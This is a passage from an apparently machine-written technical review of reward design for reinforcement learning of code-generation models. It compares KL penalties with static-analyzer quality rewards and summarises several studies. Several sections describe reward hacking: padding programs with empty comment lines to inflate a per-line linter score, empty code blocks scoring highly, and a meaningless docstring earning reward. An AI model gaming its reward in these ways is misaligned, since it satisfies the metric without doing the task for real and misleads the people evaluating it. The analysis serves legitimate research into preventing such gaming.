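| Both | 30.6 | 95.6 | 66.7 | 92.3 |

Training with tests as the only reward barely changed the larger model's code quality, but such training can make a property that the tests ignore much worse. On a set of database tasks, the same kind of training cut the share of the model's programs without detected security flaws from 88% to 6%.

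When quality was the only reward, the small model's correctness collapsed, but the large model's fell only slightly. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, also found no general collapse when they trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters only on static checks, which analyze code without running it. Qwen2.5-Coder's pass rate fell from 84.1% to 78.7% on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, but rose from 82.5% to 86.2% on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. They did not measure readability. Capable models may avoid collapse because they almost never write empty programs at the start, so training has none to reinforce.

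### Rewarding quality alongside tests

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, built a library that checks Python code with Pylint, mypy, other analyzers and some checks of their own. Each finding has a weight from 0.5 (informational) to 10 (critical). If the weights add up to $W$, the quality score is $1/(1+W)$. The reward was weighted 50% on this score, 30% on the share of tests passed, and 20% on correct formatting.

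They trained three small models with GRPO at β = 0.001 on 200 problems written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each problem included a flawed program to improve. In control runs, they left out the quality reward.

| Model | Quality: control | Quality: rewarded | Correctness: control | Correctness: rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 0.567 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.601 | 0.609 |
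| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 0.305 | 0.217 |

Expert annotators then compared code from the two Qwen models without knowing which was which. They preferred the model trained for quality in 78.6% of 159 comparisons. This is good evidence that the reward improved something people value, not only the analyzers' score. The published samples are mixed. In one, the quality-trained model dropped an unused import and added type annotations, but in another it computed a hash of the data and never used it.

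Robeyns and Aitchison also report that the quality reward made code shorter on average. The reward formula may partly explain this, since a shorter program has less code for an analyzer to flag.

The study's conclusion that correctness did not suffer doesn't hold for OLMo. OLMo's quality gain raised the reward by 0.037, while its loss of correctness lowered it by only 0.026, so the weights favored this trade. They also gave the models an incentive to ignore the tests. If the analyzers find nothing wrong with an empty code block, it receives a reward of 0.7, while a correct program with two low-severity findings receives 0.67. The models did not collapse in this way, but the KL penalty would hardly have stopped them, since at β = 0.001 even an output with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model incurs a penalty of only 0.014. The study did not try other values of β.

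A simple safeguard is to give the quality reward only to programs that pass the tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, recommends this for preference-based rewards, so that they refine correct code and don't compensate for failures. VARL does something similar by multiplying the test reward by its discriminator's output.

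In *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026) give separate rewards to individual tokens. A grammar checker flags invalid tokens, and the system traces each warning from the linter Ruff back to the tokens that caused it. An unused import can lower the reward for the import line but not for the rest of the program. The system spreads the test result evenly over all the code because it can't trace a pass to particular tokens.

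For general Python, Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues gave tests a weight of 0.7 and gave syntax, linting and matching the data flow of a reference solution 0.1 each. They set the KL coefficient to 0.1 for general Python and raised it to 0.9 for robot programs. The Python value is a hundred times the one Robeyns and Aitchison used. At that value, if linter scores run from 0 to 1, a perfect score offsets the penalty for only one nat of drift, compared with 500 nats for a perfect quality score in Robeyns and Aitchison's study.

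The pass rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model rose from 46.0% to 65.3% on MBPP. On 80 robot tasks, the number of programs that failed with Python errors fell from 77 to 11, and the number that completed the task rose from 0 to 14. These results show that a model can learn a lot under a strong penalty. They provide little evidence about style, because Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues report no linter scores after training and no runs without the linter or KL terms. The researchers also list length bias in the rewards as a problem for future work.

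### When a learned critic shapes the reward

*ExecuCritic* trains a critic alongside the coder to predict whether each program will pass its tests. For rollout $i$, it replaces GRPO's advantage $A_i$ with

$$A_i + 0.5\,\rho\,S_i$$

where $S_i$ is the critic's standardized score and $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the critic's scores and the test results in that group. If the critic ranks a group badly, $\rho$ is small and its scores have little effect.

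This doesn't fully prevent the critic from influencing style. The correlation reached about 0.7 by the end of training. At that level, if the critic scores one passing program a standard deviation above another, that program's advantage is 0.35 higher, even if the higher score only reflects neat formatting. The small KL term (coefficient 0.01) is meant to limit this influence.

This use of the penalty is plausible but untested, because none of the ablations changes the KL coefficient. The weighting by $\rho$ has better support, since removing it lowered the average pass rate on six benchmarks from 48.3% to 46.0%. The researchers saw no exploitation of the critic, and suggest that training it on test results prevented this.

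*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) offers a closer test of the penalty. It trains models on crude rewards computed from their own outputs, such as how certain they are of their answers. A KL penalty with β = 0.005 "moderately mitigates collapse" in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. So a small penalty can make a crude reward less harmful, though this reward did not measure code quality.

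### Better scores and better code

The review *Beyond Passing Tests* covers 628 studies of techniques for improving the readability, efficiency or security of generated code. It counts 561 results in which a technique improved the quality it targeted. Correctness also improved in 257 of these, stayed the same in 51, fell in 27 and varied between settings in 65. The studies did not report correctness for the other 161. Only 70 of the studies measured any aspect of quality beyond the one they targeted, so an improvement in linter scores could easily have come with an unmeasured loss in another aspect.

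The review also gives examples of scores that did not reflect code quality. Effectively empty output had a perfect maintainability index and no code smells. In a user study of a different system, reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had satisfied a static analyzer.

Its controlled re-evaluation includes GRPO training of two Gemma 4 models, with a reward for programs that pass the tests and have no analyzer findings. In the fairest comparison, the trained and original models both draw four samples per task and keep the one that an analyzer-based ranking puts first. The table compares the results. It shows maintainability issues per 1,000 lines and a language model's ratings of readability and maintainability from 1 to 5.

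| Measure | 31B: original | 31B: after GRPO | 26B: original | 26B: after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability issues | 19.2 | 12.9 | 20.7 | 14.0 |
| Cognitive complexity | 8.9 | 8.4 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| Judge's score | 4.48 | 4.51 | 4.27 | 4.44 |

GRPO removed about a third of the issues, but the changes in complexity were within the margin of error, and only the smaller model's judge score clearly improved. Human ratings, pooled over both models, rose by 0.07 points, with a margin of error of about 0.26. Across outputs from all the techniques, one rater's scores correlated strongly with the number of issues (−0.81). A measure can therefore match human judgment well across ordinary code and still overstate the improvement in a model trained to optimize that measure.

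This result is less encouraging than the 78.6% preference that Robeyns and Aitchison found, but their control model wrote code with no selection for quality, whereas the review's baseline already used analyzers to choose among four samples. Pairwise comparisons can also detect small differences that a five-point scale misses.

The effect on correctness is unclear. On HumanEval+, the trained 31-billion-parameter model scored 7.7 points lower than the original model did in a single attempt, while the trained 26-billion-parameter model scored 3.7 points higher than its original. On programming contests held after the models' training data ended, neither model's score changed by more than half a point. The re-evaluation did not compare different KL coefficients.

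### Padding a program with empty comments

Suppose a linter score is one minus the number of violations per line, and it has a weight of 0.5 in the reward. A program that passes its tests and has 4 violations in 20 lines scores 0.8. If the policy adds 180 lines that contain only a `#`, the same 4 violations are spread over 200 lines and the score rises to 0.98. The tests still pass, and the reward rises by 0.09.

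If the reference model pads one program in a thousand like this, a policy that always does so has a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The padding costs more than it gains when

$$6.9\,\beta > 0.09, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \beta > 0.013$$

At β = 0.1, the KL penalty for padding is 0.69, far more than the reward gained. Lowering β to 0.001 reduces the penalty to 0.007, so padding produces a large net gain in reward.

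A good β would stop the padding without also stopping real improvements. Suppose the reference model fixes two of the four violations in 5% of its programs, which raises the score to 0.9 and the reward by 0.05. The closed-form optimum then gives these shares:

| β | Unchanged | Two violations fixed | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 94.9% | 5.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 91.8% | 8.0% | 0.2% |
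| 0.02 | 57.6% | 37.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 45.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The penalty helps because the reference model fixes violations much more often than it pads. But no value of β works well, because a large β prevents most of the real fixes and a small β lets padding dominate. The share of fixed programs peaks at about 54%, near β = 0.013.

GRPO divides reward differences by the group's standard deviation, which makes the padding harder to stop. If all 16 programs in a group pass and only one is padded, the reward difference of 0.09 becomes about 4.1, and the KL penalty would need a β of roughly 0.6 to outweigh it.

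Changing the measure is a better solution. *CodeAssay* uses a count per logical line, and the smell score of Wakamatsu and colleagues uses a count per statement. Comments don't affect either one, so padding a program with them gains nothing at any β. The policy might find another loophole, such as adding useless statements, and the team would have to look for it in the code. Neither kind of padding raises the reward under Robeyns and Aitchison's formula, because it counts findings without dividing by length. However, the formula gives 0.25 of reward for removing the last low-severity finding from a program. If that finding is a missing docstring, adding a meaningless one may be enough to earn the reward.

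### What each approach needs and misses

| | KL penalty | Direct quality reward |
|---|---|---|
| Needs | A reference model whose style is worth keeping | A measure that stays accurate when a model trains on it |
| Misses | Faults that the reference model already has | Anything the measure doesn't check |
| Typical failure | β is too small to resist other rewards, or large enough to prevent learning | The policy finds a cheap way to raise the score |
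| Extra computation | Reference probabilities for every token | Running the analyzers, in under a second per program in Robeyns and Aitchison's study |

A quality reward can improve on the reference model's style, which the penalty can't do. If the reference model leaves type annotations out of most of its functions, the penalty will tend to make the trained model leave them out too. REAL's combined reward, by contrast, greatly raised the pass rate on the type check.

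The penalty helps preserve features that the quality rewards don't measure. An analyzer can check whether a variable name follows a convention, but it usually can't check whether the name describes the variable. Among programs with the same test and quality scores, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's preference for accurate names, though training may not preserve this preference in practice when β is small.

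Neither approach guarantees code that resembles what people write. A linter reward pushes every program toward zero violations and does not reward the policy for preserving the variety in human code. VARL's learned discriminator comes closer to rewarding human norms directly.
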